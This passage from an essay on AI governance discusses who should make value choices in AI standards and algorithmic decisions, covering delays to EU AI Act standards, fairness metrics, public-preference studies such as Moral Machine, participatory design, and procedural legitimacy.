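In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If national members supported a draft at the enquiry stage, the organisations could skip the usual formal vote and leave any comments for the next version. Companies could then use a standard to show that they comply even after a consumer group had pointed out a real fault in it. CEN and CENELEC answer that working groups will see every draft, that the enquiry remains open to all stakeholders, and that the measures are temporary. The quality management draft didn't qualify to skip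 the vote because its enquiry failed.

In May 2026 the Commission still expected the first standards to be published that year, and planned to review them afterwards. As of October 2026, none appears to carry the presumption of conformity. The EU has meanwhile postponed the rules that the standards support. National Law Review reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026. Duties for listed high-risk uses now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI in products already covered by EU safety law begin on 2 August 2028.

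### Should a standards body choose values?

*Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) argued that the real rule-making would happen in standardisation, and that the standards bodies lack expertise in fundamental rights. Gornet and Maxwell add that these bodies have no democratic mandate. Experts join through national bodies that charge membership fees, and industry is the largest group in the international organisation whose standards Europe often adopts. Neither the European Parliament nor the member states can veto a standard.

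A committee can make a moral choice by choosing a measure. Suppose one face recognition system has an error rate of 1% in four groups and 11% in a fifth, while another has 3% in all five (invented figures). If a standard uses the average across groups, which is 3% for both, the systems are equally good, but if it uses the worst group, the first is far worse. People in the fifth group therefore have a strong interest in which measure the committee picks.

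Defenders of the system argue that engineers from industry often know how to measure robustness in a medical scanner, which legislators can't be expected to know. Democratic institutions also keep some control. The Commission decides what to request and whether to accept the result, and it can write its own specifications if a standard neglects fundamental rights. But Gornet and Maxwell cite research that the Commission lacks the staff to examine standards thoroughly, which weakens this safeguard.

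The committee is more than five years old, and the legislature has had to wait for it. This makes it hard to maintain another defence of committees, that they work faster than parliaments and can update a standard without a new law, though that may be true of most products.

Gornet and Maxwell propose a division of labour. Standards would define measures and procedures, so that companies calculate false positive rates in the same way and report them. Regulators and judges would decide in each case how large a gap between groups is acceptable and how much accuracy to give up for a smaller one.

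This seems right for fairness, since a gap that is tolerable in a reminder system may be intolerable in a jail. But until a regulator or judge acts, the provider makes the choice. For many high-risk uses, providers can also assess their own compliance. According to ETUC, the draft on bias covers bias that is unintended under the provider's or user's own specifications. A company could apparently treat a gap as intended by writing it into the specification, and anyone who objected would have to rely on other law.

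### Asking the people affected

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) was the largest attempt to ask the public about driving. Its website collected nearly 40 million answers from 233 countries and territories about whom a car should spare in an unavoidable crash. People tended to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of countries that included Japan and Saudi Arabia.

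A German ethics commission, appointed by the transport ministry, had already rejected any such preference in 2017. One of its 20 rules banned distinguishing between potential victims by age, sex, or physical or mental condition, although most of the website's respondents favored distinguishing by age. Germany's parliament included a similar ban in its 2021 law on autonomous driving.

There are good reasons not to treat it as one. The visitors chose themselves, and many questions forced them to favour somebody. *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) added the option of treating people equally, and most participants took it. The apparent public preference for saving the young may therefore come largely from how the question was asked. Crashes that force such a choice are also rare. A regulator would learn more by asking how much room a car should leave a cyclist,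 even if that delays the traffic behind.

Researchers have also asked which measure of fairness people prefer:

| Experiment | Decision | What participants preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019) | Predicting crime and skin cancer | Their judgements best matched demographic parity |
| Harrison, Hanson and colleagues (2020) | Granting bail | Equal false positive rates over equal accuracy, but with large minorities on both sides |
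| Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2019) | Dividing money between two loan applicants | Shares in proportion to each applicant's repayment rate |

The criterion participants prefer seems to depend on the decision and on which alternatives the researchers offered, so these results don't show general public support for any one criterion. Most participants were also online workers, who may never have faced a bail hearing.

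In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, Stevenson and Mayson (2022) asked people to choose between being the victim of a particular crime and spending a given time in jail. Respondents considered even short jail stays very harmful. Stevenson and Mayson conclude that detention is justified only for someone with an extremely high risk of serious crime, and that no existing tool can identify such people. By this standard, a detention threshold of 25% would be far too low. Imagining jail isn't the same as experiencing it, but the method gives a county a weight it could use in a matrix.

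In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues let people help to design a working system. A charity in Pittsburgh needed to decide which organisations should receive donated food. The researchers proceeded in four steps:

1. Donors, volunteers, recipients and staff compared pairs of possible deliveries, weighing factors such as distance and poverty.
2. The researchers built a model of each person's preferences, and participants could instead write their own scoring rule.
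3. For each new donation, every model ranked the possible recipients.
4. The system combined the rankings by a voting method that gives more points for higher places.

In tests on past donations, the result sent more food to places in need than the charity's staff had, without longer journeys. But someone had to decide how much each group's vote counted, and participants gave the staff the largest share. A court that copied the method would have to decide how much weight to give the votes of defendants and crime victims.

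Patients can influence a much larger system, as they did with the rules for allocating donated kidneys. In *Voices in the Code* (2022), Robinson describes a 2007 proposal to rank patients mainly by how many years of life a transplant would add. Older patients and others objected that this would push them down the list. After years of hearings and revisions, the transplant network adopted a compromise in which predicted survival mattered mainly for the best fifth of kidneys. The process took about a decade, and patients on the waiting list died during that time.

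### Comparing the claims to decide

Daniels and Sabin faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when they asked why anyone should accept an insurer's refusal to pay for a treatment. Since people disagree about what fair rationing is, Daniels and Sabin proposed judging the procedure instead. The decision-maker should publish its reasons, rely on reasons that fair-minded people would consider relevant, and allow appeals and revisions. Someone should also enforce these conditions. The kidney task force did well on the first two conditions. A county that keeps its matrix private fails the first. Europe's standards bodies have sold access to their texts, although in 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ordered the disclosure of four standards, citing an overriding public interest.

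Legislatures have the best claim to decide how to weigh one group's losses against another's, because voters can remove legislators. But legislators often avoid the decision by using phrases that people with opposite views can all vote for, such as "appropriate" accuracy and "careful and competent" driving. A committee with a weaker mandate then has to settle the disagreement. Kentucky's bail law shows that legislators can be more specific when they want to be.

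Experts can describe the consequences of each option. A kidney researcher knows that the new equation's typical error for Black patients is 3.6 units, but has no special knowledge of how much error is worth accepting to stop using race. In practice, describing the consequences is hard to separate from choosing between the options. Experts who narrow 26 options to five have already made part of the choice, so they should publish the options they rejected.

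Courts can protect one person against a rule that suits almost everyone else, which a legislature may have little reason to do. But they have to wait for someone to sue, and they usually decide whether a rule is lawful, not whether a better one exists. Eric Loomis's case led to warnings on future sentencing reports but left the vendor's threshold for "high risk" unchanged.

Developers know their systems best and can correct a mistake within days. Their claim to decide which specification counts is weakest when the people at risk aren't their customers. A passenger who dislikes how a driverless taxi company weighs speed against caution can use another company, but pedestrians can't choose which company's taxis they encounter, and defendants can't choose which risk-scoring tool a court buys.

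Affected people have the strongest claim to be heard, since they bear the results. But they disagree, as when a defendant wants a higher threshold for detention than a frightened neighbour does, so someone still has to decide between them. Consultation can become a formality if it happens after the decision, so participants need to see the real options and their consequences early enough to change the outcome. A county could start by publishing a draft matrix, with how many more people the county would jail under it and how many arrests that might prevent, and having its elected council vote on it in public before any judge uses it.
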